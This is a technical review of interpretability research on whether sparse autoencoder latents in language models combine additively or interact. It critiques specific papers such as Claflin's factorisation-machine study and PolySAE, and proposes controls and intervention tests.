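$$\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j f_i f_j = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big]$$

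For longer lists, the machine does this for each position and adds up the results. *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics* (2017) describes a variant that keeps the positions separate, which gives a vector instead of a single number. Further layers process this vector and can learn interactions among three or more inputs.

Claflin uses the neural variant but prints the formula differently:

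$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2$$

Here the half applies only to the first term, so half of each latent's square remains, with a minus sign. The table compares the two formulas for two on/off latents with $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 3$:

| Formula | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claflin, as printed | 0 | −2 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 6 |

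The contrast is the same because each leftover square depends on only one latent. But the printed formula gives a non-zero output when only one latent is active, so it could reduce the SAE's error without combining features. This may only be an error in the write-up, in which case the results are unaffected.

### Predicting what the SAE leaves out

Claflin hypothesizes that a network stores both *feature identity* (which concepts are present) and *feature integration* (how they combine) in the same activation vector. An ordinary SAE would capture feature identity but leave much of feature integration in its reconstruction error.

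To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, using Wikipedia text. Claflin then trained a neural factorisation machine to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The factorisation machine had a linear pathway, which took a weighted sum of the latents, and an interaction pathway, which used products and gave each latent a list of 300 numbers.

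On held-out text, the error fell by about 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. The correction was mostly additive. By output size, 95.5% of it came from the linear pathway and 4.5% from interactions. These figures aren't quite shares of the improvement, because a large output doesn't necessarily reduce the error much.

The linear part is not evidence for a separate kind of information. If the SAE's decoder matrix is $D$ and the linear pathway multiplies the same latents by a matrix $W$, the two together give

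$$Dz + Wz = (D + W)z$$

which is an ordinary SAE decoder with different weights. If $D$ had already been the best linear decoder for these latents, the linear pathway would have had nothing to correct. It probably had something to correct because Claflin limited the SAE to its 250 most active latents for this comparison. Claflin also reports an error of 0.136 for the SAE, apparently without that limit. If the figures are on the same scale, letting more latents fire reduced the error much more than the factorisation machine did.

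Claflin then trained the SAE and both pathways together, with 1,024 latents active at a time. The error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an ordinary SAE, which Claflin reports as a 41.3% improvement. As before, two decoder matrices acting on the same latents can't represent anything that one can't, so any gain from the linear pathway must come from differences in training. For example, both matrices receive the same gradient, and under Adam, the training algorithm Claflin used, their sum moves about twice as fast as a single matrix would. This could matter in a run as short as 5 million tokens.

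The contribution of the products is clearer from a test of the model's predictions. Claflin replaced the activation vectors with their reconstructions and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved from the original ones (KL divergence) and how well they predicted the actual next word (cross-entropy). The table shows the improvement over the ordinary SAE:

| Pathways included | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
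| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Once the linear pathway is in place, interactions add one percentage point on the first measure and half a point on the second. Claflin credits the interaction pathway with 16.5% of the total improvement, but this figure is the improvement from that pathway alone divided by the improvement from both pathways together (roughly 8.6 divided by 51.9). In the 2026 conference version, Claflin acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap and that most feature computation may therefore be of lower order.

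Claflin also found that joint training produced two groups of latents, with squared norms of about 0.05 and 0.37. The low-norm latents had 83% of their total weight in the two added pathways (their integration share), and the others 71%. Claflin interprets this as a division of labour between integration and identity. However, the total includes the SAE's own weight for a latent, so the integration share falls automatically as that weight rises. Training can also move weight between $D$ and $W$ without changing the reconstruction. The reported correlation of −0.987 between squared norm and integration share may therefore largely result from how the share is calculated.

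### The formality and emotion experiment

Claflin's most direct evidence for interactions comes from an intervention. Claflin used a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, to break down the vectors inside the interaction pathway, and ran it on four kinds of text (formal or informal, emotional or neutral) to find latents whose activity differed between them. Latent 4022 differed most, with $F = 26.72$ and $p \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$. Choosing the most sensitive of 7,500 latents exaggerates the result, but multiplying the p-value by 7,500 to correct for this still gives only 0.00002, so the latent's sensitivity to the kind of text is probably real.

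Claflin then *clamped* this latent, forcing its activation to a chosen multiple, and measured the logits of four groups of words:

| | Neutral | Emotional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| Casual | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

An analysis of variance found an interaction between formality and emotion ($F = 5.06$, $p = 0.027$). Claflin concludes that the latent combines the two dimensions non-additively.

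The interaction was significant at every clamp level Claflin lists ($p = 0.027$ at −4, 0.026 at 0 and 0.040 at +4). The latent is off at 0, so if the analysis used the logits themselves, the interaction was present without the latent. If it used changes from the unclamped model, as Claflin's plot suggests, then removing the latent also affected the word groups unevenly. Under either reading, we can't tell whether clamping changed the interaction. To find out, Claflin would need to test whether the contrast differs between levels, for example between +4 and 0. Claflin also gives a further value for each level (0.0007, 0.0001 and 0.0004), but it isn't clear whether these are effect sizes or p-values.

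A more basic problem is that the four cells contain output words, not inputs. Suppose clamping raises the logits of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" by 0.1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The contrast across the four groups then has a size of 0.1, although a single latent produced it by adding a fixed amount to three logits. Testing whether the network combines formality and emotion requires four kinds of prompt and one readout, such as the logit of a single word.

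The p-value is also only moderately small, and correcting for just two tests would raise it to 0.054. In two useful controls, Claflin found no significant interaction when clamping the linear weights or when clamping latent 1113, which did not respond to the kind of text. These results suggest that the pattern doesn't appear under every intervention, but they don't show that the network combines the two features. Claflin also couldn't say what the latents of the second SAE represent, since the tokens that activated them most were typically "that" or a closing bracket.

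### PolySAE's decoder

Koromilas and colleagues train the products as part of the SAE from the start. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the decoder to

$$\hat h = c + C_1 p + \lambda_2\, C_2 (q * q) + \lambda_3\, C_3 (q * q * q), \qquad p = U^\top z$$

where $q$ contains the first few entries of $p$ and $*$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrices $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ turn the results back into activation vectors, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned numbers. Setting both to zero removes the products. The columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

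For GPT-2 Small, $z$ has 16,384 entries, $p$ has 768 and $q$ has 64. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but the directions for all 134 million pairs must be mixtures of the same 64 columns of $C_2$. PolySAE can therefore represent patterns that many pairs share more easily than a meaning specific to one pair.

The squares in $q * q$ also include single latents. Suppose two latents contribute 0.6 and 0.8 to one entry of $q$. Its square is

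$$(0.6 + 0.8)^2 = 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.96$$

and only the 0.96 depends on both. For on/off latents, the single squares add nothing new because $z^2 = z$. For graded latents, they let the direction that PolySAE reconstructs from one latent change with the latent's strength. Part of any improvement could therefore come from curvature within single features. Subtracting the single squares, as Rendle does, would rule this out.

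### Reconstruction and probing

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE for each model. Reconstruction error was about the same. To two decimal places, it was higher for PolySAE in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three.

The equal error of PolySAE and an ordinary SAE isn't strong evidence against interactions in the network, because an ordinary SAE can use compound latents to reconstruct the results of interactions. Still, an ordinary SAE is nearly a special case of PolySAE, so we might have expected the products to lower the error if the network contained many interactions.

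The main improvement was in probing. For each classification task, such as identifying a programming language, the researchers trained a classifier on the single latent whose average activation differed most between classes. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, rose by about 8 points. The gain was nearly 12 points for GPT-2 Small but only a little over 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

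The advantage was smaller when the classifier could use five latents. Combining the reported scores and gains gives an average advantage of between 5 and 6 points. In one Gemma comparison, PolySAE went from slightly ahead with one latent to 7 points behind with five. This fits the researchers' suggestion that PolySAE concentrates information about a class in fewer latents.

The classifiers used only the latents, not their products, so the better probing results show that training with products changed the latents. They don't show that the network multiplies the corresponding features. Requiring the columns of $U$ to be orthogonal may also have helped. In GPT-2 Small, this constraint raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9 without any products. Keeping the constraint but setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero would show how much the products contribute.

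### What the product weights mean

Koromilas and colleagues measure the strength of an interaction by the length of the pair's direction in the decoder. This strength has a correlation of only 0.06 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.82 for covariance in an ordinary SAE. They take the low correlation as evidence that the products capture composition rather than co-occurrence.

The correlation of 0.82 is a poor baseline because covariance is a measure of co-occurrence. For on/off latents, the covariance is $P(a,b) - P(a)P(b)$. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and fire together on 0.3%, the covariance is 0.0029 and the joint frequency is 0.0030, so a high correlation between the two measures is almost guaranteed. The correlation of 0.06 does show that the weights aren't just a copy of the counts, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. It would be more informative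 to retrain PolySAE from different starting weights and check whether the same pairs come out strong.

The researchers are especially interested in pairs with strong weights that rarely fire together. These pairs have the least direct data, so their weights depend heavily on what the decoder learned from other pairs, as with Alice and *Star Trek*.

The Starbucks example comes from a passage about adding espresso to beer. At the word "Starbucks", PolySAE had one active latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea", while the ordinary SAE had one for companies such as Apple and Google. The first PolySAE latent may fire because of the name's spelling and the second because of the topic, so the example doesn't show that their product points towards Starbucks. To test this, an investigator could remove the product from the reconstruction and see whether the error rises more at "Starbucks"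 than at other words where both latents fire. This test wouldn't settle whether the network stores Starbucks as its own feature.

Another example may be a better candidate for an interaction. In a passage about exercise, the phrase "weight train" activated one latent for "diet" and "fitness" and another for "train" and "rail". A plain sum of the two would include a railway component that doesn't belong, and a product could cancel it.

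To judge the pairs on a larger scale, Koromilas and colleagues considered the 10,000 most active latents, which had 292,361 pairs with non-negligible weights. For 70,000 of these pairs, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini words that activate each latent and sentences in which both were active. They asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how well the sentences matched the composite concept that the two latents imply, and 8,550 pairs (12%) scored above 0.9. However, two easily understood latents could get a high score just because both topics appear in the sentences. A fair comparison would include pairs that are active together equally often but have weak product weights.

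The researchers also tried steering GPT-2 Small towards 27 composite concepts, using 12 prompts for each. For example, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding the ordinary SAE's directions led it to name Trans Mountain. PolySAE's directions improved the rank of the intended word in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in three. They did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

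However, the steering vector was $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, without the product direction $d_{ij}$. The experiment therefore shows that these sums can steer the model, at least for concepts drawn from PolySAE's own examples. Testing the product would require adding $d_{ij}$ and comparing it with a random direction of the same length.

### Multiplying the vector's own entries

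A *bilinear autoencoder* also uses products, but it multiplies entries of the activation vector $h$ instead of learned latents. In the simplest version in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), each latent is the square of a projection of $h$, $(w \cdot h)^2$. The autoencoder reconstructs $hh^\top$, the table of all products of two entries of $h$, rather than $h$ itself. Since $h$ and $-h$ give the same table, the overall sign of $h$ is lost.

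Sums and differences of these squares can pick out regions shaped like ellipsoids or hyperboloids. Dooms and colleagues found that latents built from several squares reconstructed language-model activations better than latents with one square each. In Qwen 3.5, one latent fired on years and another on words related to the United States, and both had structure in several dimensions.

The products in this autoencoder don't show that features interact. Suppose the vector is exactly $h = a w_1 + b w_2$. Then

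$$hh^\top = a^2 w_1 w_1^\top + b^2 w_2 w_2^\top + ab\,(w_1 w_2^\top + w_2 w_1^\top)$$

Bilinear autoencoders multiply the vector $h$ by itself, so the product $ab$ appears even though the features only add in $h$. They are therefore more useful for finding features with several dimensions than for testing whether features add.

### Other causes of SAE error

Claflin looks for interactions in the SAE's error, but an SAE can also make errors on vectors that are exact sums of features, for example when it has no latent for some of those features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict the error from the activation vector for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on held-out tokens, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Missing additive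 features would produce this result, because their components remain in the error and a linear map can recover them from the vector. The predictable part also shrank as the SAEs got wider.

A missing feature can look like an interaction between two others. Suppose the vector is

$$h = a w_a + b w_b + m w_m$$

and the SAE has no latent for $m$. Suppose also that $m$ is on for 90% of the tokens where $a$ and $b$ are both on, and for 5% of the tokens in each of the other three cases. The average error is then $0.9\,w_m$ with both features and $0.05\,w_m$ in the other cases, so its contrast is $0.85\,w_m$. A decoder with products would learn a term for $a$ and $b$ even though the vector is a plain sum. In this case the product weight reflects which features occur together.

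*Shrinkage* is another possible cause. SAEs tend to reconstruct features too weakly, and Engels and colleagues found that their reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original vectors. But the linear map did more than reverse the shrinkage, because the error it predicted had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation vector. If it had only reversed the shrinkage, the two would have pointed in the same direction.

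The encoder can also make errors when features are active together. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a fixed non-linear function must make errors if the vector is a sum of features, there are more features than dimensions, and at least two features can be active at once. This holds even when a slower method could recover the features exactly. The paper calls the difference in accuracy between the encoder and the slower method the *amortisation gap*.

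A small example shows how the gap can imitate an interaction. Take three on/off features whose directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ have length 1 and lie in a plane at 120° to each other, with at most two on at once. The vector always identifies which features are on. Let the SAE use these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with a ReLU and no bias. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each feature lowers the readings of the others:

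| Features on | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5(w_1 + w_2)$ |

The error has a non-zero contrast, although the vector is a sum. Adding the term $2 z_1 z_2 (w_1 + w_2)$ to the decoder removes the error completely. An investigator who trained such a decoder would find a strong product term for two features that don't interact. Changing the encoder's weights and bias can't fix this, because no choice of them gives the right reading in every case.

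*Inference-time optimisation* keeps an SAE's decoder but replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each vector. Engels and colleagues tried one such search, gradient pursuit, on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the non-linear part of the error, which a linear map can't predict, almost unchanged. Encoder errors that this search can correct therefore don't explain much of the non-linear part.

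The non-linear part of the error may not be a good place to look for interactions, because it could consist largely of errors that the SAE itself introduces. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the SAEs got wider, provided the number of active latents didn't change. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that the non-linear part contains fewer missing features than the linear part.

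In one test, an SAE's output explained 50% of the variance in the non-linear part of its error. Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because the error is defined as the activation vector minus the output, so the output appears on both sides of the regression. Claflin's prediction of the error from the latents has the same problem.

The effect of SAE errors on the model's predictions is also weak evidence of missing interactions. Claflin cites a finding by Gurnee that these errors disturb next-word probabilities more than random errors of the same size. But Engels and colleagues report that in later work this gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. The original result may therefore be due more to unrealistic random errors than to anything missing from the SAE.

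### Controls for fitted products

Most of these explanations can be tested by changing one part of the method at a time:

| Possible cause of the improvement | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The linear decoder fits badly | Refit it by least squares, then measure what the products add |
| The SAE lacks latents | Compare with a wider ordinary SAE that has the same number of parameters and active latents |
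| Single latents have curved effects | Give both decoders the squares of single latents |
| The encoder misreads latents that fire together | Estimate the latents again by inference-time optimisation |
| Other changes to the decoder help | Set the product coefficients to zero, keep everything else and retrain |

Claflin trained a second SAE directly on the error, which would help show whether missing latents were responsible. But Claflin reports only "no added significant reconstruction loss", which could mean that the second SAE matched the factorisation machine or that it failed to improve on the first SAE.

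Researchers could also run the whole method on synthetic vectors made by summing known features with realistic frequencies and co-activation. Any products it found would be false positives. Adding a few known interactions to the same vectors would then show how large an interaction must be for the method to find it.

For a real model, the most direct check is to take pairs with strong product weights and write new prompts for all four cases. The contrast of the activation vectors should point along the fitted direction $d_{ij}$, and more closely than it does for pairs with weak weights. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction can't produce this contrast, because it is computed from the network's own activations.

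## One compound feature or two interacting features

Suppose the activation vectors for two on/off features follow this formula exactly:

$$h = a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 + ab\,d_3$$

If $a$ is "star" and $b$ is "coffee", we can read the formula in two ways. On the *product reading*, the network has two features, and their product contributes $d_3$. On the *compound reading*, it has a third feature $c$, "Starbucks", which is on whenever both of the others are, and the vector is a plain sum:

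$$h = a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 + c\,d_3$$

Both formulas give the same vector for every input, so more activations from this layer can't show which reading is right. A non-zero contrast therefore doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, under which any function of the text can be a feature, including $ab$.

The compound reading also claims that the effects of $a$, $b$ and $c$ add, which these data can't test. Three on/off features have eight combinations, but only four occur here, because $c$ is on exactly when $a$ and $b$ both are. The data never include a vector with $c$ on and $a$ off, for example. Real text sometimes includes other combinations. If the vector for coffee under the stars lacks the $d_3$ component even though $a$ and $b$ are both on, then $c$ is not simply $ab$, and the product reading is wrong.

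Finding a Starbucks latent in an SAE doesn't show whether the network has one compound feature or two interacting ones either, because the sparsity penalty favours composed latents in both cases. The SAE can have latents for "star only", "coffee only" and "both" that point along $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, with only one active at a time. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the total activation when both features are on is 1.73, compared with 3 if each direction had its own latent.

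### Evidence that could separate the readings

Any set of vectors can be written as a sum of features if we allow enough features, since each input could have its own. We therefore need a criterion besides fit to choose between one compound feature and two interacting features. One candidate is *description length*, the amount of information needed to write down the features and any error they leave.

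Take 100 features in GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. There are 4,950 pairs. The compound reading gives each interacting pair its own direction. The product reading is more economical if the directions follow a shared rule, such as

$$d_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} v_{ik}\, v_{jk}\, g_k$$

Here each feature has a list of ten numbers $v_i$, and all pairs share ten directions $g_k$. (PolySAE's products of two latents have this form.) The rule takes $100 \times 10 + 10 \times 768 = 8{,}680$ numbers:

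| Description | 10 interacting pairs | All 4,950 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate directions | 7,680 | 3,801,600 |
| Shared rule | 8,680 | 8,680 |

A list of compound features is shorter than the rule when only a few pairs interact, but when most pairs interact and roughly follow the rule, the rule is shorter by a factor of more than 400.

The description length also includes the bits needed to encode the errors. Suppose separate directions for all pairs would leave 1% less variance unexplained than the rule does. If the errors are normally distributed, encoding them would then take about 5.6 fewer bits per token. The extra 3.8 million numbers take about 61 million bits at 16 bits each, so separate directions give the shorter description only beyond about 11 million tokens. An investigator should therefore check whether the conclusion changes with the amount of data.

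A more direct test is to fit the rule to some pairs and predict the contrasts of others. Separate directions give no information about pairs left out of the fit, so they can't do better than predicting a contrast of zero. If the rule predicts much better than that, the product reading has captured something general. This is plausible for words like "very" and "not", which modify many other words in similar ways, but hardly for Starbucks, because other pairs give no evidence that a company has that name. The best description may well be a rule with a list of exceptions, which would take 47,080 numbers if there were 50 exceptions.

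Knowing where in the network $d_3$ appears also helps. If the contrast has no component along $d_3$ before some layer but has one after it, that layer probably computed the combination. Both readings are then partly right, because the features interact in that layer and later layers receive a compound feature. But if "Starbucks" is a single token, the model looks up a vector for the whole word at the start. It may add information about coffee only later, in which case it never combined "star" with "coffee".

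Finally, an investigator can subtract $d_3$ from the vector to try to change the compound without changing its parts. If the model then stops treating the text as being about the company but still treats it as being about coffee, later layers use $d_3$ as a separate feature. The test works only if $d_3$ is a new direction. If instead $d_3 = -0.3\,d_1 - 0.3\,d_2$, subtracting it only strengthens the two parts, and the interaction is better described as gain control, for example from normalisation, than as a compound feature.

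### Composition and superposition

The parts may be as doubtful as the compound. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares several ways for on/off neurons to represent coloured shapes, using examples from Thorpe (1989). With four colours and four shapes, they look like this:

| Code | Neurons | Neurons active for a red square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | 1 |
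| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 |
| Dense code | 4 | Anywhere from 0 to 4 |

Olah calls the eight-neuron code *compositional*. In this code, colour and shape add, so every contrast is zero. In the 16-neuron code, the neuron for red squares has a contrast of 1. A linear probe can detect red in this code by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, even though, in Olah's view, the code has no "red" feature. Successful probes for "star" and "coffee" therefore don't show that the network stores the two concepts as separate parts.

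A later layer can use a weighted sum of the 16 neurons to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, which the compositional code doesn't allow. The compositional code also can't distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a blue circle next to a red square, because both pairs activate the same four neurons. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which may encode information by reference and have no meaning of their own in terms of the input. So a direction that appears only when two features are both present might be a marker that links them rather than a compound concept.

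Olah argues that composition and superposition use the same limited set of activation patterns. A group of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. If only one feature is present at a time, the same neurons can represent up to $2^m$ features, although reading them back requires a non-linear step. Networks can mix the two strategies because most combinations of features are rare, which leaves patterns free for other features.

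### Splitting latents into parts

If SAE latents are the network's basic units, they shouldn't split into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE, for GPT-2 Small, had 49,152 decoder directions, and the meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with "E".

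The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%. To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. For example, the description "scientist" would be enough to tell an Einstein latent from a rugby latent, though not from a Max Planck latent.

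The unexplained 45% is especially relevant to choosing between the readings, because it should contain any component of the Einstein latent that is specific to Einstein and doesn't come from its parts. But it also contains the error from approximating each latent with about four entries from a small dictionary. Training several SAEs and checking whether Einstein's remainder points in the same direction each time would help distinguish an Einstein-specific component from this error.

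Leask and colleagues also moved latents between SAEs of different sizes. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Adding latents like these to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely. Other latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as we would expect if they were compounds. Neither size gave a dictionary that was both complete and impossible to split.

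Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent compounds by training both SAEs together. The main SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction $w_i$ that the meta-SAE can rebuild well:

$$p_i = \exp\big(-\lVert w_i - \hat w_i\rVert^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction. For a direction of length 1 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0.37 if the meta-SAE captures nothing. In principle, this should push a latent away from $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ and towards $d_3$, the part that the other latents can't supply.

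Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large, alongside a meta-SAE with 1,800. The best setting reduced the average size of phi between latents by 7.5% and raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. Levinson also scored each latent's description by how well a language model could use it to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but the new latent scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs. Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with the weight on the penalty, but phi increased by about 3% at the largest weight.

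Most examples of successful splits involve words with several meanings. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the jointly trained one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". These meanings rarely apply at once, whereas "scientist" and "German" are both true of Einstein. The results are therefore better evidence of separating meanings than of breaking compounds into parts. The split also didn't make "too" easier to describe, since the original latent scored 0.73 and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson also accepts that the Einstein feature may deserve a dictionary entry even if it can be split.

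### Features with several dimensions

Some features resist splitting for a different reason. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers, not just one, to the inputs on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they form either of the following:

- **Independent parts.** Knowing one part gives no information about the other, as might be true of a place's latitude and longitude.
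- **A mixture.** The parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

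Correlation is not enough to show whether two coordinates are independent. For points spread evenly around a circle, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation, yet knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the circle doesn't change this. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week formed such a circle, with a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions revealed it. Among 1,000 groups, the circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28.

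The models also use these circles. The researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the model's representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer's logit almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's vector.

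Anthropic suggests continuity as a reason to call something one multi-dimensional feature instead of several features that occur together. For example, a model might place midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Mistral 7B does something close to this when it shifts "very early on" a given day towards the previous day and "very late on" towards the next.

A curved feature is not an interaction. Suppose January is at (1, 0) on the circle of months and April is at (0, 1), and that French text adds a fixed vector in some other direction. The contrast between month and language is zero, although the months lie on a curve. Now suppose that French text instead doubles the size of the circle. January moves to (2, 0) and April to (0, 2), and the contrast is

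$$(0,2) - (0,1) - (2,0) + (1,0) = (-1, 1)$$

Month and language now interact, whereas the two coordinates of the circle are just added together in the activation vector. The coordinates are linked because only some combinations of them occur. Like co-activation, this is a fact about the distribution, which is what the separability and mixture tests measure. The paper acknowledges that its definitions are purely statistical.

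Using the circle can still require an interaction. Counting zero or three months from January or April gives January, April, April and July. With July at (−1, 0), the contrast of the answer's position is

$$(-1,0) - (0,1) - (0,1) + (1,0) = (0,-2)$$

so no sum of a "starting month" effect and a "number of months" effect can produce the right positions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such cases. In their model, each feature contributes a point on its own curve or surface (a *manifold*), and the activation vector is the sum of these points. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each manifold was spread over many partly redundant latents, each covering a small region. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the work took place, gives the example of temperature in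 its own account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the same curve.

This can mislead someone looking for interactions between latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which latents fire together, with $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i u_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

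Here $u_i$ reflects how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents tend to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that cover separate parts of one manifold tend to have strongly negative couplings. For example, a latent for freezing temperatures and one for scorching temperatures would have a negative coupling because a temperature can't be both, not because one latent suppresses the other. Physicists call such couplings interactions, but they describe the distribution of activity, not a function that combines features.

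Bhalla and colleagues also doubt that comparing decoder directions is a good way to find these groups. In their comparison, couplings and conditional firing rates separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, but decoder similarity did not. However, the comparison covered only nine latents, and grouping by decoder direction did find the circles in GPT-2 Small.

### What counts as a feature

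Researchers disagree about whether the choice between one compound feature and two interacting features has a correct answer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ask whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They take no side but point out that similar features appear in different models, which suggests that features are more than a quirk of one network. This similarity doesn't favour the compound reading over the product reading, since two networks could also learn the same product.

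Their practical standard for a good set of features is that we can say when each feature is active and what effect it has on later layers, and that the features together account for much of what the layer does. More than one set could meet this standard, so it doesn't settle whether there is one compound feature or two interacting ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the latents are the real units.

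Multiplication gives a simple example of two equally good descriptions:

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

A network can compute $xy$ with some neurons that respond to $x + y$ and others that respond to $x - y$. Every neuron seems to mix two features if we treat $x$ and $y$ as the features, but if we treat the sum and difference as the features, each neuron responds to only one and the results add.

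Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything that way. For example, it isn't clear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A network might also need internal variables that don't correspond to anything in the input, like the counter in a program's loop. And some knowledge may not be stored anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero can choose one move over another because of a long search, with no internal variable that represents the reason.

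One commenter replied that current methods can't distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and it being true of features that people don't understand. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that doesn't break down into operations on directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. Another commenter suggested that MLP layers are already an example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but noted that in the theory of superposition, MLPs also operate on directions. Smith added that if the strong hypothesis were true, wide enough SAEs should converge on one set of features, but there was no sign of this even in toy models. In a later review, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong", but that SAEs remain useful for exploration.

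Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. On that view, "Starbucks" is a separate feature if later layers respond to $d_3$ differently from how they respond to "star" and "coffee", regardless of which formula best describes the activations.

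## Testing by intervention whether effects add

An investigator can find out how later layers use "star" and "coffee" by changing the activation vector and running the rest of the model. Four runs give an interaction contrast: one with the original vector, one without the star component, one without the coffee component, and one without either. Ordinary text may not contain examples of all four cases, but an intervention can create them for any pair of latents.

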